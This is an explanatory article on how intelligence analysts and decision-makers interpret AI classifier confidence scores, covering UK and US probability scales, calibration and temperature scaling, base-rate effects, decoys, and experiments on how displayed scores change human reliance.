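# How intelligence analysts and decision-makers read AI confidence scores and uncertainty displays

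## Model scores, probability words and confidence ratings

A confidence score is a number, usually between 0 and 1, that a machine-learning model attaches to one of its outputs. Tools that sort satellite images, match faces or transcribe recordings produce such scores. An intelligence analyst who uses one of these tools has to work out what the score means for the question at hand, then usually restate the conclusion in the profession's standard probability terms before an official reads it. An uncertainty display is any number, word or graphic that shows a user how uncertain an output is. Its purpose is to help people rely on a model when it is right and set it aside when it is wrong. Experiments can test whether displays do this or mostly make people surer of whatever the model produced, but few have tested serving analysts with AI tools.

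### From the image to the written assessment

This section mainly concerns all-source analysts, who combine every available kind of source into an assessment for decision-makers. In Britain, the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA) sets their standards. Their sources include secret reports, academic journals and the press, according to PHIA's *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023). The framework separates analysis, the detailed examination of intelligence, from assessment, which adds a judgement about what the material means for the customer (the official who will use it). Analysts fit the available information together, then describe the whole situation in the assessment, even when some information is missing.

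The customer receives a document with a fairly fixed form. PHIA's *Common Analytical Standards* (2025) recommend a set of key judgements or a summary that a reader can extract quickly. Each judgement should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe, so that events can prove it wrong. Analysts should also identify the sources that matter most to the key judgements, and keep a fully referenced version for audit. The official who reads the key judgements may therefore never see the raw material, or any score a model gave it.

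In a hypothetical case, a satellite image shows a vehicle parked at the edge of a military base. An image classifier, a model that assigns pictures to categories, labels the vehicle a missile launcher with a score of 0.90. The minister who will read the assessment mainly wants to know whether the unit is preparing to fire.

Sherman Kent, who helped to found the CIA's Office of National Estimates, described a very similar case in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A briefing officer reports that a photographic mission has found a new airfield with a 10,000-foot runway, that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield, and that its owners will "probably" lengthen the runway sooner or later. Kent treated the airfield's existence as near-indisputable fact and its military character as a judgement that was about 90 percent certain on circumstantial evidence. The forecast about the runway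 had almost no evidence behind it, and perhaps no one could have known the answer, since the owners might not have decided yet.

The launcher case has the same structure: a vehicle is there, it is probably a launcher, and somebody may intend to fire it. Kent's officer could support his 90 percent by pointing to the parked military aircraft and the layout of the support area, but the analyst with the classifier may not know what produced the number.

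### Three quantities called "confidence"

In this case, "confidence" can mean the model's score for its label, the probability that the analyst's judgement is correct, or the soundness of the basis for that judgement.

If the model is well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the outputs it scores at 0.90 are correct, the analyst can read the score of 0.90 as a 90% chance that the vehicle is a launcher. Only testing can establish whether the model is calibrated on images like this one. Even a perfectly calibrated score applies only to the label and gives no information about what the crew intends to do.

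The probability of the judgement also depends on how likely a launcher in this position is to be preparing to fire. Suppose the other evidence puts that chance at 30%, and no other vehicle in the unit could fire. The probability that the unit is preparing to fire is then 0.90 × 0.30, or 27%. An analyst who applied the label's 0.90 to the judgement would report it as highly likely, when the same evidence makes it unlikely.

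Analytic confidence is a rating of the basis of the judgement. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) defines it as reflecting how sound and stable the foundations of the probability assessment are. The UK form, the Analytical Confidence Rating, has three levels (high, moderate and low), and analysts choose one with an evaluation tool that covers three criteria:

- Information Base: the information and sources behind the assessment. For the launcher this might be one image and one classifier.
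- Analytical Rigour: how the analysts examined that information, for instance whether they considered a decoy or a routine exercise.
- Complexity & Volatility: how the subject itself affects the assessment. A mobile unit can change its posture within hours.

A short statement goes with the rating and explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from, what effect it has and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

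The classifier's score, the estimated probability and analytic confidence can change separately. Suppose a second satellite pass and an intercepted message both point to a routine exercise. The analyst would then assign a lower probability to the unit preparing to fire, with higher analytic confidence, while the classifier's score for the original image would stay at 0.90.

Analysts and their customers have found it hard to keep probability separate from analytic confidence, even when no model score is involved. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which sets common standards for the American agencies, released a 2019 research paper on the subject in 2024. The paper argues that people get confused because the factors that matter for a probability matter equally for the confidence level attached to it. In its invented example, "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia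 tomorrow" is plausible with moderate confidence, but "Sylvania almost certainly will invade Freedonia tomorrow" is nonsensical with low confidence, because a weak basis cannot support near-certainty. The paper also notes an apparent habit of defaulting to "moderate". If that habit is real, the rating helps customers less than its definition suggests.

To reduce confusion between confidence and likelihood, US Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), forbids analysts to state a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. Analysts may base their confidence on the logic and evidence behind a judgement, the quantity and quality of the sources, and their own understanding of the topic, but the directive sets no criteria for each level. Analysts could also confuse a model's score with a confidence level, for example by writing "high confidence"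 because a classifier returned 0.90. That would be a mistake because the score applies only to the label the classifier assigned, not to the whole body of evidence.

### The probability scales

Both countries assign probability ranges to a list of standard terms, known as estimative-probability language. The table compares the seven ranges in the British list, the Probability Yardstick, as PHIA published them in March 2025, with those in Directive 203. The rows are matched by position on the scale, but the ranges often differ.

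| UK term | UK range | US terms | US range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to about 5% | Almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10–20% | Very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | about 25–35% | Unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to below 50% | Roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | about 55–75% | Likely; probable | 55–80% |
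| Highly likely | about 80–90% | Very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to below 100% | Almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

A probability of 42% is a "realistic possibility" on the British scale and "unlikely" on the American one. The American ranges meet at their edges, while the British ones leave gaps, so 93% has a term only on the American scale. Defence Intelligence (2023), the British military's assessment body, explains that the gaps are deliberate because a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy.

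PHIA's reason for using words at all is similar. Most intelligence judgements do not rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% can make them look more precise than they are. This seems right for the judgement about firing, because the 27% above came partly from a score and partly from an estimate of the unit's behaviour, which nobody measured. The argument is weaker for the label, because that number comes from data and can be tested against known cases.

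Kent encountered the problem after an estimate of March 1951 called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent had in mind about a 65 percent chance of an attack, and the official had assumed something far lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20 to 80 percent.

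Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table of odds. They first tried to attach numbers to eleven phrases, but decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. They then started from the numbers instead and settled on five grades. "Almost certain" stood for about 93%, give or take 6, and "probable" for about 75%, give or take 12. Colleagues whom Kent called the "poets" resisted, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. He also found that photo-interpreters had their own scale, on which "probable" meant roughly what he meant by "almost certain", so the same word could stand for different odds in an image label and a written estimate.

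*If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a January 1976 trial in which analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence arm, put percentages on their judgements and added a letter, A, B or C, for their confidence in the source material. The trial did not involve AI. DIA then surveyed 750 readers of one of its products and received 128 replies. Most respondents liked the percentages and believed that they increased their confidence in the information and in DIA's judgement, but there was little enthusiasm for the letters. DIA kept the percentages for a time and dropped the letters. The replies came from real defence customers, which is rare in this field, but the survey recorded preference and felt confidence without testing whether the percentages led to better decisions.

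Official standards became stricter after the Iraq war. The October 2002 US estimate on Iraq's weapons used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence products properly expressed uncertainty or confidence, and Directive 203 followed in 2007. The 2015 version added the rule on separate sentences. In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review recommended that the intelligence community reconsider its conventions for expressing uncertainty. The UK Government's response, *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2005), reported new guidance on language, a box in each top-level assessment describing the information behind it, and a new professional head for analysts, which was the origin of PHIA. The Yardstick began in Defence Intelligence in the early 2000s.

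The British probability ranges have also changed since, which matters for reading older experiments. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015) reproduced the Defence Intelligence scale, which defined "realistic possibility" as 25% to 50%.

### Accepting and rejecting a model's output

In this literature, reliance is a behavior. In *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI* (2025), Liao contrasts it with trust, noting that an experimenter can observe whether a user adopts an output, whatever the user feels about the system. Calibrated reliance, which many researchers call appropriate reliance, means following correct outputs and rejecting incorrect ones.

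| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | Calibrated reliance | Underreliance |
| Model wrong | Overreliance | Calibrated reliance |

In earlier work on automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance "misuse" and underreliance "disuse". *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts insecure code from a language model despite having the expertise to act differently. According to *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (2023), people often rely on AI both too much and too little because they cannot tell correct advice from incorrect, and aids such as explanations have rarely helped as much as designers expected.

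If a classifier labels 100 images as launchers at 0.90 confidence and 90 do show launchers, an analyst who accepts every label accepts ten wrong ones (overreliance), and an analyst who rejects every label rejects 90 correct ones (underreliance). Neither can use the score to tell right labels from wrong ones, because it is the same for all 100 images, so they would need other evidence. A display that only makes people more willing to accept outputs will reduce underreliance but increase overreliance. An experiment that reports only how often users agreed with the model therefore doesn't show whether they could tell right outputs from wrong ones. Even a rise in overall accuracy may come from users deferring more to a model that is usually right.

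The table classifies each decision by its outcome, and Guo et al. (2024) object that this definition is all-or-nothing. They also distinguish two causes of a bad decision. A user may misjudge how likely the AI is to be correct, or may judge that well but apply the wrong rule for when to follow it. A rule may also look wrong because the user weighs the possible errors differently than the researcher assumed. If missing a launch would be far worse than a false alarm, acting on a label can be sensible even if it has a fair chance of being wrong.

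### Why the evidence comes from two kinds of study

Experimenters need to know when the model was right before they can fill in the two-by-two table. In intelligence work, they may learn a unit's true intentions late or never, and they have little access to analysts. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from analysts working without AI or from online participants working with it.

In a typical analyst study, Ho and colleagues asked 34 Canadian intelligence analysts taking an intermediate course to rate how well various numerical probabilities could substitute for each of eight probability phrases, then checked the results against similar ratings from 27 UK analysts. Such studies can show how professionals understand the terms they write and read every day, but because they involve no model, they cannot show what an analyst does with a classifier's score of 0.90.

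In online experiments, researchers can recruit hundreds of people, assign displays at random, choose tasks with known answers and control how often the AI errs. This lets them measure overreliance and underreliance directly and show that one display changes behaviour more than another. But the participants usually have no training in estimative language, no second source to consult and no minister waiting for the answer. Professional habits might make analysts more resistant to a misleading score than these participants are, but could equally make them comfortable with any figure that looks like a probability. Online results therefore seem more useful for learning how a display can mislead than for estimating how often it would mislead a serving analyst.

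## How a model produces a confidence score, and how far it can be believed

The 0.90 on the launcher image comes from a short calculation. A typical image classifier is a neural network that turns the picture into one raw number, called a logit, for each label on its list. A logit can be positive or negative and has no fixed range. A higher logit means the image more closely fits the patterns the network learned for that label.

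A function called softmax then converts the logits into scores that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. With n labels and logits z₁ to zₙ, the score for label k is:

score for k = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ)]

Suppose the list has three labels, and the vehicle gets logits of 4.0 for missile launcher, 1.5 for fuel truck and 0.5 for crane. The exponentials are 54.6, 4.5 and 1.6, which add up to 60.7. Dividing each by the total gives scores of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. The tool reports the label with the largest score, so the analyst sees "missile launcher, 0.90".

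Softmax only compares the labels on the list. If the vehicle is a combine harvester and the list has no such label, the three scores still add up to 1 and one of them may be high. The scores also depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting 10 from every logit leaves them unchanged. Logits of −6.0, −8.5 and −9.5, which indicate a poor fit to all three labels, therefore produce the same 0.90.

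### From scores to detections

A tool that searches wide areas may score far more vehicles than anyone can look at, so its designers set a threshold. The tool reports a vehicle as a detection if its launcher score reaches the threshold and discards it otherwise.

Suppose testers run such a tool on images whose contents they know. With a threshold of 0.50, it reports 1,000 detections, of which 620 are launchers. Raising the threshold to 0.70 leaves 500 detections, of which 370 are launchers, so the proportion correct rises from 62% to 74%, but the tool now misses 250 launchers that it reported at 0.50. At 0.90 it reports 200 detections, of which 160 (80%) are correct, and it misses 460 of the launchers it reported at 0.50. The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a launcher than to check a false alarm.

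An interview in The Cipher Brief, a national-security news outlet, describes this stage in American imagery intelligence. Computer-vision models process the collected data and produce detections. For warning, the models look for departures from the usual baseline, while for targeting the result has to separate combatants from non-combatants. The two tasks plausibly call for different thresholds, since a warning analyst can check and dismiss a false alarm, while a false detection in targeting could contribute to a strike on the wrong people. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page by the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, describes automatic detection in Maven, the Pentagon's flagship AI project. The agency took over Maven's imagery work in January 2023, and military analysts now use Maven's detections in several workflows. An analyst who receives such detections needs to know the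 threshold, because without it an empty result could mean that the area held no launchers or that several scored just below the threshold.

### Why a score need not be a probability

The softmax formula does not ensure that labels scored 0.90 are correct nine times in ten. The score depends on how the network was trained. The usual method penalises the network for each training image by the negative logarithm of the score it gave the true label, so a score of 0.90 brings a penalty of 0.105 and a score of 0.99 brings only 0.010. Once the network labels nearly every training image correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty by raising the scores, although it may not make the network more accurate on new images.

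*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made this problem widely known. The paper compared a small, older type of network with a much deeper one on a standard set of photographs in 100 categories. The deeper network was more accurate, but its average score was well above its accuracy. During part of its training, its probabilities got worse while its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%. So a developer who selects models by accuracy alone may choose one with misleading scores. Later theory suggests that the cause is more complicated than overlong training. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, point to results in which calibration gets worse and then better, or the reverse, as a model grows.

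### Measuring calibration

Guo and colleagues define perfect calibration as a condition on every possible score p:

P(label is correct | score = p) = p, for all p between 0 and 1

The probability here applies to a particular population of images, so the same model can meet the condition for one region or sensor and fail it for another.

A calibrated score can also be useless. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Accuracy*, a study of satellite-image models, that a model could output the base rate (the share of examined cases in which the thing sought is present) for every input and still be calibrated. Such a score would not help the analyst judge any particular vehicle.

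Testers check calibration by grouping outputs with similar scores into bins and counting how many in each bin were correct. The 1,000 detections above fall into three groups:

| Score | Detections | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share of all detections | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 200 | 160 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.030 |
| 0.75 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| 0.55 | 500 | 250 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

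A calibration plot puts the score on the horizontal axis and the accuracy on the vertical one. This tool's three points are (0.55, 0.50), (0.75, 0.70) and (0.95, 0.80). A calibrated tool's points would lie on the diagonal, where accuracy equals score. This tool's points all lie below the diagonal because its scores are higher than its accuracy, which means it is overconfident.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the plot to one number. It is the average gap between score and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the outputs:

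ECE = sum over bins of (outputs in bin / all outputs) × |accuracy − average score|

For this tool it is 0.030 + 0.015 + 0.025 = 0.07, so the scores are on average seven percentage points away from the observed accuracy. The gap that matters most to an analyst is larger, at 15 points. It occurs among the detections with the highest scores, which people probably check least. Guo and colleagues also define a maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, and suggest it for high-risk uses. Here it is 0.15.

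Both measures depend on the testers' choices. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that ECE is sensitive to how testers draw the bins and to small test sets. Suppose a bin holds equal numbers of outputs scored 0.81, of which 91% are correct, and outputs scored 0.85, of which 75% are correct. The average score and the average accuracy are both 0.83, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though every score in it is off by ten points. Chance can also produce a gap between score and accuracy. With 300 detections in the middle group, an accuracy of 70% has a margin of error of about five points either way, so the gap in that group could be due to chance. The 15-point gap in the top group is too large to explain that way.

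### Temperature scaling

The most common repair, temperature scaling, is applied after training. It divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before applying softmax. Developers choose the T that gives the true labels the highest overall likelihood on a calibration set, which consists of labelled images held out from training. A temperature above 1 lowers the top score. With T = 2, the logits of 4.0, 1.5 and 0.5 become 2.0, 0.75 and 0.25, and the launcher's score falls from 0.90 to 0.68.

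This simple method worked well in the 2017 experiments by Guo and colleagues. It cut the deep network's calibration error on the 100-category photographs from 16.5% to 1.3%, and a text classifier's calibration error on news articles in 20 categories from 8.0% to 4.1%.

Dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order, so temperature scaling never changes the label. A fuel truck that the model labels a launcher keeps that label, with a lower score. A single temperature also cannot correct every part of an uneven plot. Suppose the tool in the table chooses between two labels, launcher and other. Lowering its 0.95 score to the observed 0.80 takes a temperature of about 2.1, but this would make the tool underconfident in the middle of its range. A score of 0.75 would fall to 0.63, although 70% of those detections were correct.

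The calibration set can also cause problems. Mattei and Loureiro show that if the model makes no errors on it, the best-fitting temperature is zero, which pushes every top score to 1. This probably happens because the calibration set is too small, and the method would then make overconfidence worse. As a simple safeguard, they suggest forbidding any temperature that would raise the scores. There is no equally simple safeguard against a calibration set that differs from the images the tool will be used on. Guo and colleagues assumed that the training, calibration and test images all came from the same distribution, which is often untrue for intelligence targets.

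### When launchers are rare

A model's scores can also be wrong in a new place, even if every image is clear and every launcher looks as it did in training, because launchers may be more or less common there. Suppose testers calibrated the tool on vehicles of which half were launchers, and an analyst now uses it in a region where only one vehicle in a hundred is a launcher. A vehicle that scores 0.90 there has only about an 8% chance of being a launcher.

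The calculation uses Bayes' rule in its odds form. Write s for the score, π for the base rate where the tool was calibrated and π′ for the base rate where the analyst uses it. In the original setting, the odds that a vehicle with this score is a launcher are s/(1 − s). Those odds combine the evidence in the image with the base-rate odds, π/(1 − π). Dividing out the old base-rate odds isolates the evidence, and multiplying by the new ones gives:

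new odds = [s / (1 − s)] × [(1 − π) / π] × [π′ / (1 − π′)]

For the launcher, the odds are 9 × 1 × 1/99, or 0.091. A probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds, so the probability is 0.091/1.091, or about 8.3%.

Counting vehicles gives the same answer. If a score of 0.90 is calibrated where half the vehicles are launchers, launchers must receive it at nine times the rate of other vehicles. Suppose 9% of launchers and 1% of other vehicles receive it. Among 10,000 vehicles in the new region, 9 of the 100 launchers and 99 of the 9,900 other vehicles would get the score, so only 9 of the 108 detections would be launchers.

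The formula assumes that the score was calibrated in the original setting and that the analyst knows both base rates. It also assumes that launchers and other vehicles each produce the same spread of scores as before, with only their proportions changed. If the new region has many long fuel tankers that resemble launchers, the true figure is below 8%. The new base rate is usually the hardest to establish. If one vehicle in ten were a launcher, the answer would be 50%, and if one in a thousand were, it would be under 1%, so a rough guess about the base rate can matter more than the score. An analyst should also choose a base rate that fits the case. Vehicles parked at a missile base are more likely to be launchers than vehicles in the region as a whole, but an analyst who uses the location to set the base rate cannot also count it as separate evidence.

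Temperature scaling cannot make this correction. With two labels, it can lower a score of 0.90 towards 0.50 but never below it. The correct adjustment lowers the score to 0.08, which changes the label. Mattei and Loureiro prove more generally that, among adjustments that are linear in the logits, temperature scaling is the only one that never changes the predicted label.

### Changed conditions

The base-rate correction works only while the images resemble those the model was trained on. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in the defence news outlet Defense One, reports a failure that Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described in 2021. An experimental target recogniser first received data from a sensor used to search for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another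 sensor used to search for several missiles from almost directly above. Its accuracy was about 25%, while its confidence implied that it was right 90% of the time. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data.

The 25% score Simpson described came from a test with a different sensor and viewing angle, though Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25% "in real conditions". His account is an official's summary of one experimental program, and the article does not give the number of images. It is still the closest thing to an operational example, because an intelligence tool would regularly be used under changes like these.

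Lehmann and colleagues provide the measurements that Simpson's account lacks. They trained a small classifier on top of each of 16 image encoders, the parts of a network that turn a picture into features. Some encoders had learned from satellite or aerial imagery and others from everyday photographs. On clean images from four remote-sensing datasets, both groups were right about 84% of the time, with an average calibration error between 0.03 and 0.04. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity.

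At the middle level of cloud, average accuracy fell to 34%, and calibration error exceeded 0.2 for all but one encoder. At the highest level, average accuracy was 15% and calibration errors ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Noise did more damage than cloud, and blur did much less. Almost every model became overconfident. The encoders trained on satellite imagery were more overconfident than the general ones at every severity, though a buyer might expect the opposite from a specialist model.

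Temperature scaling did not help. The researchers fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset, because a developer would rarely have labelled examples of the conditions a model will later face. Under mid-level cloud, the satellite-trained encoders had an average error of 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. The researchers also tried setting aside the 10% of images with the lowest scores, a common way to send doubtful cases to a person. This helped less as conditions worsened, because many of the errors had high scores, and an analyst who checked only low-scoring detections would miss them.

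The faults were simulated, and a person can see that something is wrong with a cloud-filled image even if the score does not fall. Lehmann and colleagues also did not retrain the encoders themselves, which might have changed the results. But buyers would struggle to avoid the problem by picking a well-calibrated model, because how the encoders ranked for calibration on clean images barely predicted how they ranked under cloud. Developers don't usually publish the relevant figures either. None of the 152 papers on satellite foundation models that the researchers checked reported a calibration measure of this kind.

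Calibration errors are smaller when the images change less. *M-PFT* (2026) tested vision-language models, which match images to written labels, on four altered versions of a standard photograph collection, including sketches and artistic renditions. Their average calibration error was 0.039 without any training for the task, and the paper's tuning method reduced it to 0.020. Another paper, *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026), reports an average of 0.044 for an untuned model across ten image collections, but 0.091 on the satellite images among them. A sketch of a dog still clearly shows a dog, whereas heavy cloud hides what is in the picture, which probably explains much of the difference from the satellite study. A low average error on ordinary photographs is therefore weak evidence that a score for a partly obscured military vehicle can be trusted.

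Roschewitz and colleagues studied changes that occur in practice, such as new locations, different medical scanners and shifts in base rate. They trained 420 models on eight tasks. Models built on a foundation model, which has already been trained on a very large general collection, were consistently better calibrated than models trained from nothing. Temperature scaling also worked better under changed conditions when the researchers added unrelated photographs of textures to the calibration set. About one for every ten ordinary images was reasonable. However, this often worsened calibration on familiar images, and the added photographs tended to do harm when the scores of several models were averaged. Averaging itself improved calibration overall. In the satellite study, averaging helped only partly under cloud, and for at least one encoder it increased the error at the highest severity.

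There is less evidence of this kind for text. Mattei and Loureiro, citing 2025 work by Nakkiran and colleagues, report that language models are fairly well calibrated after their initial training, but that later reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning both make calibration worse. This finding concerns changes to the model rather than to the documents it reads, but it does mean that a team using a language model to sort intercepted messages should test the exact version it uses, on its own kind of message, instead of relying on results for an earlier stage of the model.

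Calibration can also get worse without anyone changing the tool. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report by the Alan Turing Institute for the UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals agency GCHQ, cites research in which models got worse over time in 91% of the cases studied, as new data drifted away from the training data. The report adds that errors can accumulate when one model's output becomes another's input. If one model finds vehicles correctly 90% of the time, and another identifies correctly found vehicles with 90% accuracy, the pair gets both steps right only 81% of the time, but an analyst who sees only the second model's score would read 0.90.

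### Deception

Unlike clouds, an opponent can choose what the satellite sees. Suppose that at one base the tool gives 100 vehicles a score of 0.90, and 90 of them are launchers. The opponent then parks 60 decoys there, built well enough to earn the same score. Now there are 160 detections, all scored 0.90, but only 90 of them, or 56%, are launchers. Camouflage instead pushes the scores of real launchers below the threshold, so the analyst receives no detection.

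Past calibration tests offer little protection against deception, since they contain only the tricks that the testers knew about. The Defense One article treats Simpson's result as a reminder that opponents could exploit such tools with spoofed data. Hughes and colleagues did not study attacks on AI systems but recommended future research on them, and they list adversarial training (training a model on manipulated inputs so that it learns to resist them) among the available defences. An analyst who suspects deception needs evidence that the same decoy would not affect, such as an intercepted message or a reading from a heat sensor.

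### How collection can raise a model's scores

Hughes and colleagues describe another way scores can become misleading, even without an opponent, in AI-enriched intelligence (intelligence derived wholly or partly from machine learning). A biased model influences what an agency collects, the agency collects more data with the same bias, and the model then assigns higher confidence scores to its predictions on that data.

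Suppose developers train a model mostly on images of launchers parked at large, paved bases. It gives vehicles at such bases high scores, so collection managers order more pictures of them. If developers then retrain the model on those pictures, using some of its own earlier detections as labels, the training data will contain more of the scenes it already scores highly, and some of its mistakes will be labelled as correct. Its scores for vehicles at paved bases may climb from 0.80 to 0.95, while launchers hidden in forests stay rare in the data and keep scoring below the threshold. An analyst could easily read the rising scores as new corroboration, although no independent source has confirmed the detections.

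Hughes and colleagues infer this risk from how such systems work; they did not measure it. But the conditions for it may become more common, because NGA plans to use AI in directing its collection, through a service that will continuously present options to collection managers. If a model's detections help shape those options, its developers would need to test it on pictures that someone chose without its help, labeled by people who had not seen its scores.

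## What a displayed score does to reliance

A displayed score can change how often an analyst agrees with the model, how often the final answer is correct, and how sure the analyst feels about that answer. Each can change without the others. For example, an analyst who sees scores such as 0.90 beside "missile launcher" may accept more of the classifier's labels without being right more often, or may accept the same labels but feel surer of them.

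Most experiments that measure these effects use a judge-advisor design, in which a participant answers a question alone, sees a model's answer with or without a score, and then gives a final answer. Nearly all the participants were recruited online. One experiment tested clinicians, but none tested serving intelligence analysts.

### More trust in high scores, but no gain in accuracy

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment in which 72 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each record listed eight attributes, such as age and occupation, and showed how many in ten people with each attribute earned more than that amount. Participants practised on 20 records with feedback, then judged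 40 more. They made their own prediction first, then chose between it and an AI model's. They earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

Half the participants saw a score, phrased as the number of times out of ten that the model was correct on similar people. The researchers had checked that these scores matched the model's accuracy. They drew the records evenly from five score bands between 50% and 100%, so participants saw more uncertain cases than they would have in a random sample. Some participants saw the model's prediction, while others had to decide whether to delegate the case without seeing it.

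People who saw the scores chose the model's answer more often, mainly when the score was above 80%. Between 50% and 80% the scores made little difference, although people seemed to follow the model slightly less when the score was under 60%. Participants without scores followed the model at about the same rate whether its confidence was very high or close to chance. The scores had the same effect on people who had to delegate without seeing the model's answer.

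Reliance therefore moved in the right direction, but the scores made no significant difference to the accuracy of the final answers. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, and the model was right 75% of the time. With only nine people in each of eight conditions, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how confident participants were in their answers.

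They suggest that accuracy stayed flat because the same records were hard for the model and the participants. When the score was high, participants usually agreed with the model already, so extra trust changed few answers. A low score gave participants a good reason to doubt the model, but their own answers on those records were no better than the model's.

In a hypothetical case, an analyst and a classifier each judge whether 200 vehicles are launchers. The classifier gives 100 of them high scores and is right about 90, while the analyst is right about 85. Of the 100 with low scores, the classifier is right about 60 and the analyst about 55. Following the classifier on every vehicle gives 150 correct labels. Following it only on high scores, and using the analyst's labels for the rest, gives 145. If an intercepted message let the analyst label 75 of the low-scored vehicles correctly, the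 second approach would give 165.

The possible gain also depends on whether the analyst and the classifier make the same mistakes. In the example of the 100 low-scored vehicles, without the intercepted message, cloud might hide the same details from both. The analyst might then be wrong on all 40 vehicles that the classifier gets wrong, and on five others. In that case, at most 60 labels can be correct, however the analyst chooses between the two answers. If the analyst's 45 errors are unrelated to the classifier's, both are wrong on only about 18 vehicles, and at least one is right on the other 82. To reach 82, the analyst would have to know which answer was right every time the two disagreed, and a score gives only part of that information.

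Zhang and colleagues tried to give people an advantage over the model by withholding marital status, the most important attribute, from it in half the conditions and telling participants so. This did not significantly change how often participants followed the model. But the restricted model was almost as accurate as the full one in testing (83% against 84%), so the extra attribute may have given people little to correct. Instead of a score, nine participants in a small follow-up saw a chart of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. They followed the model at about the same rate whatever its confidence.

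### Better and worse models

Zhang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, in which the model was right 87% of the time and people were right 51% of the time. Every aid the experimenters added made participants accept more of the model's answers, both right and wrong. Participants' accuracy still rose because the model was usually right.

Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, in *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (2023), varied the accuracy of the AI model. They asked 135 Mechanical Turk participants to sort 192 photographs, most of them distorted by noise, into 16 categories such as bear, knife and oven. Each participant worked with an image classifier that was less accurate than people, about as accurate or more accurate. When scores were hidden, the screen highlighted the classifier's top label in a fixed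 green. When scores were displayed, it could highlight several labels, with darker green for higher scores. Participants learned the right answer after every image.

With the weakest classifier, showing the scores raised the odds that participants would switch from their first answer by 56% and cut the odds of a correct final answer by 23%. With the best classifier, showing the scores cut the odds of switching by 30% and raised the odds of a correct answer by 14%. With the middle classifier, it raised the odds of switching by 41% but did not significantly change accuracy. The effects on accuracy are modest. If 70% of answers were correct without scores, a 23% cut in the odds would leave 64% correct, and a 14% rise would give 73%.

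The scores led people to change their answers more often with the worst classifier and less often with the best. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect calibration was the reason. The worst classifier had the largest calibration error, so its scores may have misled people, while the best classifier's scores may have helped people who were already sure of an answer keep it when the classifier was unsure. The experiment cannot confirm this, because accuracy and calibration changed together. The shaded display also showed the classifier's second and third choices, which the plain display hid, so the scores may not account for the whole effect.

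Participants rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and switched less often when they were surer of their first answer. The researchers did not report whether the display changed those ratings.

Satellite-image models became both inaccurate and overconfident when Lehmann and colleagues added simulated cloud. Similar conditions could make an intelligence tool behave like the weakest classifier, and an analyst might then do better without seeing the score.

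### Bars, percentages and the user's own confidence

Two experiments at Missouri University of Science and Technology measured how confidence changed. In Subramanian's master's thesis, *Communicating uncertain information from deep learning models to users* (2021), 286 online participants typed what they saw in 24 photographs. One group had no help. The others saw either one label or five from an image classifier, and some of them also saw a bar showing each label's score, without a number.

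The labels helped much more than the bars did. Participants without help gave the exact label for 25% of the images. Those shown a single suggested label did so for 46% without a bar and 49% with one. Those shown five ranked labels did so for 49% without a bar and 50% with one. The effect of the bars was not statistically significant.

Average confidence was 63% without help. With one AI label, it was 71% without a bar and 66% with a bar. With five ranked labels, it was 73% with or without a bar. Subramanian interprets the 66% figure as a sign that a bar reduces confidence when there is no alternative label to compare. The evidence for this is only suggestive, because the significant differences were between the groups with AI labels and the group without help, and the thesis does not report a significant difference between the two single-label groups.

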